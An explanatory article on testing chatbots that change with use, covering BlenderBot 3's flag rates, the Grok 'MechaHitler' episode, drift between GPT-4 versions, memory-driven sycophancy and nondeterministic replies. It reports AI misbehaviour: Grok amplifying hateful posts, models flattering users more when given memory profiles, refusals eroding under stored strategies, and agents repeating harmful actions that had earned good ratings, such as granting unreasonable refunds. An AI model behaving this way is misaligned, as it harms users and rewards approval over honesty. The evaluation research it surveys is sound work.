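# Evaluating a chatbot that learns from its conversations

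## What a learning chatbot is and what was reported about BlenderBot 3

A learning chatbot is a conversational program whose later replies depend on earlier conversations. It can learn by storing memories, by rewriting its own instructions as it goes, or by being retrained on what users typed and how they rated its answers. Evaluating such a program means finding out how well and how safely it replies while it keeps changing. Between tests only days apart, it may have stored new notes about its users or started running on a newly trained model.

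Most current chatbots are built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Training sets the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how probable each continuation is. Some ways of learning from users change these weights, while others change only the text the model receives.

The main case here is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta AI, Meta's research arm, opened to the American public in August 2022. The model is weak by present standards, but it is useful to study because Meta published both the rate at which users flagged its replies and independent ratings of replies from the same deployment.

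### Four ways a chatbot can change with use

The mildest change happens within a single conversation. The software developer Simon Willison explains that language models are stateless functions, which take in text, produce a continuation, and keep nothing. The chat program makes the model appear to remember by sending it the whole conversation so far at every turn. A user who mentions a nut allergy in her first message can get a nut-free recipe in the tenth because the first message is still part of the input. Once she opens a new conversation, the model no longer has that information. Every ordinary chatbot adapts this way, so doing so is not enough to make one a learning chatbot in the sense used here.

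Long-term memory carries information across conversations. The program writes short notes to a store outside the model and later puts the relevant ones back into the input. Meta AI built such a store into BlenderBot 2, the predecessor of BlenderBot 3, for conversations that continue over days, weeks or even months. ChatGPT users can now keep explicit saved memories, and the system can also draw on past chats. According to OpenAI, the information drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates its selection of what to remember, and deletions take time to spread through the system. The same model can therefore give two people different answers to the same question for reasons that neither of them sees.

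Some systems also rewrite their own instructions. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests three methods for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. The first retrieves stored memory items. The second rewrites part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The third edits the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent. All three leave the model's weights unchanged, because retraining after every session would cost far too much and further training on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities.

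Retraining in batches changes the weights. Developers collect conversations, train a new version on them and replace the old version with it. The weights don't change between releases. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a recent form of this cycle, in which the developer deploys a model, gathers records of its interactions on the users' side, extracts lessons from them, transfers those lessons into the weights on a server and deploys again. Retraining can be worth the expense. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) argues that weight updates can absorb strategies and reasoning routines that a short memory entry cannot hold, though a small editable memory is enough for routine updates.

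In the remaining case, the weights change continuously while people are using the system. *Interactive Training* (2025) gives an example from outside chat, NeuralOS, which imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard input. Over 14 days, the developers collected 746 demonstration sequences from real users. They fed these into a training run already in progress and kept uploading the newest weights to the public site. Batch and continuous updates differ in degree. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trains on a stream of user actions and sends new weights to its users every 10 minutes, or up to 144 versions a day, so a test lasting an afternoon would span dozens of versions.

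BlenderBot 3 had the first two kinds of change, and Meta planned to retrain it in batches. The technical report released with it states that the model "is not updated online", but Meta's newsroom announcement for general readers, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), has the subtitle "An AI Chatbot That Improves Through Conversation", which could suggest that the bot improved continuously. During the deployment the bot could gather notes about a particular user, but its weights could change only when Meta retrained it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) presented a new version, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They had trained it on conversations and feedback from the public site.

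### How BlenderBot 3 replied and how users rated it

BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as BlenderBot 2, and builds on OPT-175B, a general language model that Meta had already released. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the longer research announcement, describes a modular design that produces each reply in several steps.

When a message arrives, the system first determines whether to search the internet and whether to consult its long-term memory, which holds notes about the user and the bot's own persona. For a search, the model writes a query and takes what seems relevant from the results a search engine returns. The model then composes a reply from the conversation so far and any information retrieved from the search or memory. For example, if a user writes that she is going to Lisbon next week, the bot might look up the city, retrieve a note from an earlier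 chat that she likes tiles, and suggest a museum. It might also store the trip as a new note.

Before the reply reaches the user, a separate model called a safety classifier labels it safe or unsafe. If the reply is labeled unsafe, the system sends a canned response instead and tries to change the subject. As Xu and colleagues point out, any offensive reply that a user saw had therefore passed the classifier.

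The website let users see some of how the bot worked. Clicking on one of the bot's messages opened a window headed "Why This Message", with information on how the bot had produced it. A "look inside" page listed the memories the bot had formed about the user and itself. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, studied this interface with 40 participants in the United States, who each chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes and then answered questions about it.

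Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon next to it. Clicking the thumbs down opened a short menu of reasons: the reply was off-topic, nonsensical, rude or inappropriate, spam-like, or bad in some other way. To flag a reply as offensive, a user had to notice the problem, stop chatting, click the icon and choose "rude or inappropriate". One participant told Behrooz and colleagues that evaluation would have to wait at least until the chat was over.

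### The published flag rates

A flag rate is the number of flagged replies divided by a total, called the denominator, and it depends heavily on which replies that total includes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, and users give a thumbs up or down to only 60 of them and flag 3 of those 60. The flag rate is 0.3% if the denominator is all replies and 5% if it is only the replies that users rated. Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things.

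Nobody can read every reply of a busy chatbot, so evaluators often read a sample. In a random sample, every reply has the same chance of being selected, as when a computer randomly picks 200 out of 1,000. The first 200 replies of the day would not represent the whole day well if people chat differently in the morning. Replies that users chose to rate are not a random sample either, because users had some reason to rate those replies.

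Different random samples give slightly different estimates, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true proportion. If raters find 10 inappropriate replies in a random sample of 1,000, the estimate is 1% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 in 10,000, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

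At the launch on 5 August 2022, Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.16% of BlenderBot 3's replies as rude or inappropriate, and claimed a 31% gain in overall rating over BlenderBot 2. Meta's newsroom announcement gave the figure as "only 0.16%". Neither announcement gave the total number of replies, which the technical report lists as 9,197, collected from the 175-billion-parameter model before the launch. About 15 replies were therefore flagged. If the 9,197 replies were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1% to 0.27%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one heated conversation can produce several flags.

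The public demo soon produced offensive replies that made the news. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, described Meta as defending an "occasionally anti-Semitic" chatbot. The quotation in his headline came from a note dated 8 August by Joelle Pineau, then head of fundamental AI research at Meta, which Meta AI added to its announcement. By then the company had collected 70,000 conversations. Pineau reported that 0.11% of replies had been flagged as inappropriate, "from feedback provided by 25 percent of participants on 260K bot messages". If the percentage is of those 260,000 messages, it amounts to about 286 replies.

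Her wording leaves it unclear whether the 260,000 messages are all the replies the bot had sent or only those sent to the quarter of participants who gave feedback. The first reading seems a little odd, because 260,000 replies over 70,000 conversations is fewer than four per conversation, whereas the data that Xu and colleagues later analysed contain about twelve. Early visitors may have left sooner, though. The difference matters because a rate among people who use the feedback buttons will normally be higher than a rate among everyone.

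The later, much larger count covers 5 August to 17 November 2022 and includes only users who agreed to share their conversations. Users flagged 0.10% of the 2.76 million replies as inappropriate, and 31% of users gave some feedback, positive or negative.

| Period | Replies counted | Inappropriate | Nonsensical | Off-topic | Source of the rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Before launch | 9,197 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 1.2% | Meta AI |
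| First days, to 8 August | 260,000 | 0.11% | 1.36% | 1.0% | Meta AI |
| 5 August to 17 November | 2,762,243 | 0.10% | 1.04% | 0.85% | Xu and colleagues |

The first column of percentages is not evidence that the bot grew more polite. The 0.11% figure lies inside the interval around the first percentage, and the bot's weights did not update as people chatted. The last two periods also overlap, so their percentages are not independent.

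The launch announcement also uses the wrong unit for some complaint rates. It correctly gives the 0.16% as a share of replies, but it reports that 1.1 "percent of users" flagged replies as incorrect or nonsensical, 1.2% as off-topic, 0.12% as "spammy" and 0.46% as having other issues. The technical report gives these same figures as percentages of the bot's replies. The share of users who complain can be much higher than the share of replies flagged. If 100 users receive 10 replies each, and 11 of them each flag one reply as nonsense, 1.1% of replies are flagged but 11% of users have complained. A reader who relied on the announcement would conclude that almost everyone was satisfied.

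Even with the unit corrected and the denominators supplied, the figures are hard to interpret. It is unclear which system they describe, because each reply depended on weights, memories, search results and a safety filter, some of which could differ between users or from day to day. A second test might also give a different result, since the users would be different and the bot can answer the same message in more than one way. It is also unclear how much of the harm a flag rate captures. More than two thirds of users in the longest count never gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and independent raters who read a sample of replies from that deployment judged 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged.

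## Deciding which version of the chatbot is being tested

A chatbot's state is everything that shapes its next reply. Because the state can differ between users and from day to day, an evaluator has to choose which one to test. She also needs a snapshot, a saved copy of that state, to test again later. If scores drop next month, she can rerun the test on the snapshot to find out whether the chatbot has changed or something else lowered the scores, such as stricter new raters.

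### What shapes the next reply

A reply from BlenderBot 3 depended on the code that selected the model's input, as well as on the weights, memories, search results and safety filter. According to Meta, the input to the larger versions was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). When the memories stored for a user did not all fit, the program sampled some of them, favouring those that shared keywords with earlier messages. Two attempts with identical stored memories could therefore give the model different selections of them.

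| Part of the state | How an evaluator can preserve it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy them if the developer releases them; otherwise request a dated version | Retraining, or a switch to another model |
| Instructions | Save the full text that reaches the model | An edit by the provider or by the chatbot itself |
| Code that assembles the input | Copy it if it is public; otherwise note the date | A software update |
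| Long-term memory | Export it, or rebuild it from the same conversations | Every conversation, and the provider's rules for selecting notes |
| Conversation so far | Save the transcript | Every message |
| Search results | Log each query and the pages it returned | Anyone who publishes on the web, and the search engine |
| Safety filter | Save the classifier and its threshold | An update by the provider |
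| Sampling settings | Record them | New default values |

The provider can change most of these parts without telling anyone. Sampling settings control how much chance affects the choice of each word, so the chatbot can give different replies to the same message even when its state is perfectly preserved.

Search results are the one part that an evaluator can't save in advance, because nobody can copy the live web. She can only log the results that came back. She can later feed the logged pages to a new version of the bot to compare how the two versions handle the same material. This stops working once the new version writes a different search query, because the log has no results for it. The alternative is to let both versions search live on the same day.

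A developer can save everything else in the table, but an outsider usually can't. Meta released BlenderBot 3's weights and code and promised updated snapshots, so other researchers could run the model themselves. However, a downloaded copy starts without the notes the public site had gathered about its users.

Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot mostly depend on the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Some providers include a date in the model's API name. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used versions of GPT 4.1 Mini dated 14 April 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025, but the name they gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no date. They could not test the commercial chatbots' memory features because the companies did not offer them through the API. It was also unclear how the companies extract details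 from past conversations and pass them to the model.

An outsider in that position can test either a dated model version without the company's memory feature or the consumer app with whatever combination of parts the company is running that day. Saving the list of memories the app displays doesn't fully solve this problem, because ChatGPT, for instance, also draws on past chats.

### How a change outside the weights broke Grok

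xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The code sat upstream of the bot, and the update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. They stayed active for 16 hours.

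xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove components to see whether the behaviour goes away, and traced the failure to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for humanlike, engaging replies. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier hateful posts in a thread instead of answering responsibly or declining.

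xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that also appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If its account is accurate, the weights did not change that night, and an evaluator who had saved only the weights could not have reproduced the failure. The weights still matter to the explanation, though, because they determine how a model responds to such instructions. A different model might have read the same three lines and declined anyway.

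The account also leaves some doubt about how much the three lines explain. Engadget observed that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, which fits poorly with the idea that it was echoing users. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had made another change only days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, when it updated Grok's public instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders cannot separate the effects of two changes made so close together, but xAI could, because it was able to run the system with and without each line.

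xAI made Grok's system prompt public in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and the company blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt did not prevent the failure two months later, because the harmful instructions reached the model through other code. An evaluator therefore needs the complete text that reaches the model. If she can't get it, she can send the same short set of messages every few hours and watch for sudden changes in the replies. A weekly check would probably have missed this fault, which lasted 16 hours.

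Willison (2025) recorded on his blog that Grok 4, a new version of the model, had no answer when users asked for its surname, so it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier episode. Reports of the chatbot's past behaviour had become part of its current state without a memory store or retraining, so a test with search switched off would not have found the problem. xAI responded by changing the prompts again, this time to keep Grok from searching when users ask about its identity.

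### The chatbot a new user meets

An evaluator with a complete record of the state still has to choose which version of the chatbot to test. New users get a bot with default settings and no memories of them, while people who have used it for weeks get replies that depend on what it has stored. A developer may care most about whether the bot gets better or worse from one update to the next. A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

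The version a new user meets is the easiest to test. Sending requests through the API comes close to testing it, but leaves out any instructions and filters the consumer app adds. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could send them the same questions. They left the system prompt at its default and set the randomness of the replies low.

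When asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 answered 84.0% correctly in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's drop does not by itself show that it had become worse at mathematics.

The details make that conclusion doubtful. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's March answers averaged 638 characters, but its June answers averaged about four, enough only for a yes or no. The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), and because half of the numbers were prime, it scored close to 50%. When Chen and colleagues asked the questions without requesting reasoning, the March version's score dropped to 59.6%, while the June version's stayed at about 51%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from writing out the steps, which the June version no longer did in response to the same prompt. This test can't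 rule out that a different prompt would have brought the reasoning back.

The programming results show even more clearly that a chatbot's behaviour can change without it losing ability. The researchers gave each version 50 problems and submitted its output directly to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which kept it from running as submitted. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed.

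Which number matters depends on the use. A company whose software runs the model's code automatically would have seen most of it fail in June, even if the underlying programs were good. The 10% figure is the wrong one for someone asking whether GPT-4 had become a worse programmer. An evaluator should decide before the test whether to measure behaviour under a fixed prompt or the best the model can do. Keeping the raw replies also helps, since Chen and colleagues could not have rescored the code from pass rates alone.

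The models' safety also changed in different directions. On 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31% by June, while GPT-3.5 still answered 96%.

Many of a chatbot's answers can also change without much effect on its overall score. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. To see how much of this could be chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, and only 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June.

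### The chatbot after weeks of use

A regular user's chatbot takes more work to test, because the evaluator first has to give it a past. She also has to keep the test itself from becoming part of that past. The procedure is as follows:

1. Build several histories, either from the conversations of users who agree to share them or from scripts. Include light and heavy users.
2. Run each history through the chatbot in the normal way, so that it writes its own memories, and save a snapshot at the end.
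3. For each test message, load a new copy of the snapshot, send the message, and record the reply along with any search results.
4. Discard the copy. Start the next test from the original snapshot.

Suppose that in one test a user says he doesn't trust doctors, and the bot stores this as a note. The next test asks about chest pain. If both tests run on the same copy, the bot may play down the need for a doctor because of the first test, and the result will depend on the order of the questions. Running each test on a separate copy prevents this. An outsider who cannot copy a chatbot's memory could set up several accounts with the same history and use each for one test, although the accounts may not end up with identical memories.

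Jain and colleagues used real conversation histories to study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks and made an average of 90 queries each. Individual totals ranged from 14 to 277, so no single history could represent a typical user. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

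The models replied with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from those conversations. For each history, each model gave three replies per conflict, for a total of 1,140 replies per model and type of context. The changes below are estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
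|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

About three in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to a new user were sycophantic, but the figure rose to roughly three in four when the model had a user profile, so testing only the new user's chatbot would have understated the problem. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not show the problem under either condition, so an evaluator can't assume that memory has the same effect on every model.

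It's less clear what caused the increases. The profile contained less information than the conversations it summarized, yet for three models it had a much larger effect. It also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. They also tested conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with the student. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so some of the effect came simply from having a long input. Isolating the effect of the stored facts would also require testing the personalization instruction with an empty profile.

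Llama 4 Scout's figures need particular caution because they cover only the histories with which it still worked. The model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated ones, and the researchers excluded those cases. The histories contain replies from GPT 4.1 Mini, so four of the five models were continuing conversations they had not conducted. A developer testing its own chatbot can avoid this by letting the bot build its own history, as in the procedure above.

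Memory can weaken refusals too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own work, including a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and distilled strategies from them, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any stored strategies, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

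Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently. The refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%, and attacks still succeeded 13.1% of the time. A safety test of the underlying model would not have revealed either result.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the histories by hand to see whether an agent would pick up bad habits from past success. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent whose earlier reassurances had been well received told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business. Without memory, none of the models did so in any case. This is good evidence that memory can cause such failures, but it doesn't show how often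 they happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the histories to bring the problem out.

### The chatbot's path through successive updates

A chatbot that passes a test today can fail it three updates later. To track such changes, an evaluator can use a table from continual learning, the field that studies how models acquire new skills one after another. She prepares a test set for each update, so if the first update is meant to stop the bot from joining in with insults, test set 1 checks for that. After every update, she runs all the test sets. Each entry in the table, R(i,j), is the score on test set j after update i. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adds a row 0 for the model before any update.

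Here is an invented example with three updates:

| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any update | 96 | 90 | 84 |
| After update 1 | 98 | 91 | 85 |
| After update 2 | 92 | 97 | 86 |
| After update 3 | 95 | 96 | 98 |

Backward transfer measures how much later updates helped or damaged what the bot had learned earlier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, credit the measure to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. For each earlier test set, one takes the score after the last update, T, and subtracts the score just after the update that the set belongs to. Backward transfer is the mean of these differences:

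BWT = [(R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

In the example, test set 1 went from 98 to 95, a change of −3, and test set 2 went from 97 to 96, a change of −1. The mean change is −2 points. This excludes test set 3 because no later update could have lowered its score.

Some problems appear in the full table but not in this number. After update 2, the score on test set 1 had dropped to 92, and people who used the bot then got the worst version of it. Backward transfer doesn't reflect the dip because the score had partly recovered by the end. The final score of 95 is also lower than the 96 the bot scored before any update, so the updates left it slightly worse on this test. Averaging can also mislead, because a loss of 25 points on safety and a gain of 21 on humour would give the same −2.

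Studies measure forgetting in different ways. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the score on each earlier test set with its score one stage before. By this measure, update 3 in the example had an average effect of +1, because test set 1 rose from 92 to 95 and test set 2 fell by one point. The other definition gives −2 for the same table, and both results are correct.

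Liu and colleagues also show that a model with frozen weights can forget. They taught a model to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, by changing only its instructions. After the biology stage, its score on the financial questions fell by 25.10 points with ordinary prompt optimization, in which a program keeps rewriting a single prompt, and by 1.56 points with their method, which keeps several prompts and checks each revision against earlier examples. A chatbot that rewrites its own instructions therefore needs the same regular tests as one that retrains its weights.

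*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) offers a way to run such tests on both. Its protocol treats a weight update, a rewritten prompt and a new memory as different ways of getting from one state to the next. It gives each method the same computing budget and records the same set of scores for each. On a similar sequence of tasks, GEPA, a prompt-optimization method, improved by almost 40% on the financial questions and then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. Only one of the eight methods finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. That method trains the model's weights while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. These results all come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a large commercial chatbot.

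Some old answers ought to change, so not every drop is damage. The same study compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and separated facts that had changed from facts that had stayed the same. A good update should change the chatbot's answers about the first group and leave its other answers alone. The same applies to a chatbot's notes about its users. If a woman moves from Lyon to Lisbon, a test that still expects "Lyon" will mark the correct answer wrong. An evaluator should keep separate test sets for answers that should change and answers that should stay the same.

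When a score drops, Kim and colleagues show that the model may still hold the information it seems to have lost. They tested language models much smaller than most current chatbots on classification tasks. The last layer of these models, the head, turns the model's internal representation of a text into an answer. The models often seemed to have forgotten the old tasks severely when scored on the head's answers. But when the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained a new classifier on its internal representations, the classifier performed nearly as well on the old tasks as the model originally had. In several cases, retraining only the head closed 96 to 99% of the gap between the model and one that had learned all the tasks together.

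The score from the trained head is the relevant one for judging the replies that users receive, since users never see the information inside the model. The other measurements help a developer who has found a drop work out how to repair it. They require access to the weights, so an outsider testing a commercial chatbot can usually evaluate only the replies.

The remaining choice is how often to test. Shao and colleagues tested models that retrained on data they had generated themselves, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps, with tests every 10 steps. They also tested a customer service agent that learned through memory, checking it every 10 rounds in a 100-round simulation. Its safety stayed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it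 associated refunds with good ratings.

Each of those tests used only 10 queries, so one changed answer moved the result by 10 points, and the exact shape of the curve is not very reliable. The timing of tests still matters, because an evaluator who had tested this agent only at the start and at round 50 would have passed it. Frequent tests narrow down when such a change happened. If the evaluator also saves a snapshot at each test, she can go back to the last good one and replay the conversations that followed until the behaviour changes.

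## Repeating a test when the replies differ

An evaluator who loads the same snapshot twice and sends the same message each time can still get two different replies. If one is harmless and the other is offensive, she needs to know how often each occurs, which she can't learn from a single attempt.

### Why a fixed snapshot gives different replies

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a reply to a dubious request has a 90% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure". About one user in ten will get "Sure", and because the model continues from the text already there, it will probably go on to comply. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero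 it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the reply should never vary.

In practice, replies to the same test can differ because the computer makes tiny rounding errors that depend on how many other requests it is handling. Live search adds more variation, since the results can change between attempts minutes apart. With BlenderBot 3, chance also affected which memories reached the model when they did not all fit.

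Horace He explains the rounding problem in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. It arises as follows:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The busier the service, the larger the batch.
2. To score the possible next tokens, the model has to add up long lists of numbers, and the chip divides this work among many small processors. With a large batch, each processor can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch some processors would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces and combine the partial results at the end.
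3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and the order matters because the computer keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.
4. The scores of the possible next tokens therefore differ slightly from one batch size to another. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, the other one can come out on top.
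5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the two replies can go on to diverge completely.

No text passes from one user's request into another's. Other users' requests affect a reply only through the size of the batch, which users can't see or control.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other 8 with "New York City".

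The company then rewrote the routines that do the additions so that they add in the same order at every batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company attributes much of the slowdown to software that it had not yet optimized.

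A more common explanation is that replies differ because the processors finish in a different order each time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes it in order to dispute it. When the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was the same every time, although the processors were working in parallel. If finishing order were the cause, an evaluator would get varying replies even on a machine only she used, but if batch size is the cause, she can get identical replies by sending the same batch to the same machine.

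Replies can also differ because of the hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, the most likely next token was "know" in one setup (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") but "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). One small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, was tested on AIME 2024, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. When they did the calculations with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on AIME disappeared.

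The remedy from Thinking Machines Lab can still give different results on different types of chip, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. That paper presents a method for getting identical results across chip types. Rounding also affects replies at ordinary temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding hardly changes the probabilities of tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible, but has a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

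Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot can't apply any of these remedies, because the provider controls the batching and the hardware. They may not even be able to set the temperature. GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

Changing a chatbot's temperature setting, where that is possible, can change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a programming agent that solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who wants to know what users experience should repeat the test at the settings users get.

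### How far scores move between runs

An overall score usually varies less than individual replies, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation that remains. They ran three models on the same 500 programming tasks, each with two control programs and at two temperatures, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. At that setting, one model solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. A developer who compared an unlucky run of the old version with a lucky run of the new one could therefore report a five-point gain even if the new version was no better.

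Small gains take many runs to detect, and halving the gain quadruples the number needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain requires about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

Other recent tests found less variation. *Jais 3* (2026) describes running each model in a family of Arabic-language models three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The standard deviation was highest on one benchmark, at 4.2 points, while results on the larger benchmarks were very stable. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a model called Astra, set to low effort, attempted the same 50 computer tasks five times. Its score averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score every time.

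Conversations probably vary more between repeats of a test than answers to single questions do. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points over three trials of general tasks, but higher values on tasks with several turns, in which a program played the user. In a conversation, each reply affects the next message, so a small early difference can grow.

An average score can also stay stable while individual results change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models five times on each of 28 physics-software tasks. The models' average scores varied little between runs, but 49 of the 280 model-task combinations passed in some runs and failed in others. In a safety test, such changes can matter more than the average.

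*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently four small models refused harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A second language model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests had mixed results at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judging model, which sometimes labelled replies inconsistently. Results were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 requests about self-harm. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

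Larsen suggests repeating each request until the most common label is reliable, with more repeats at higher temperatures. This helps an evaluator estimate a chatbot's usual behaviour, which may not be the main concern. If a chatbot refuses a request 95% of the time, its most common label is "refuse", but a user who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, provided the attempts are independent.

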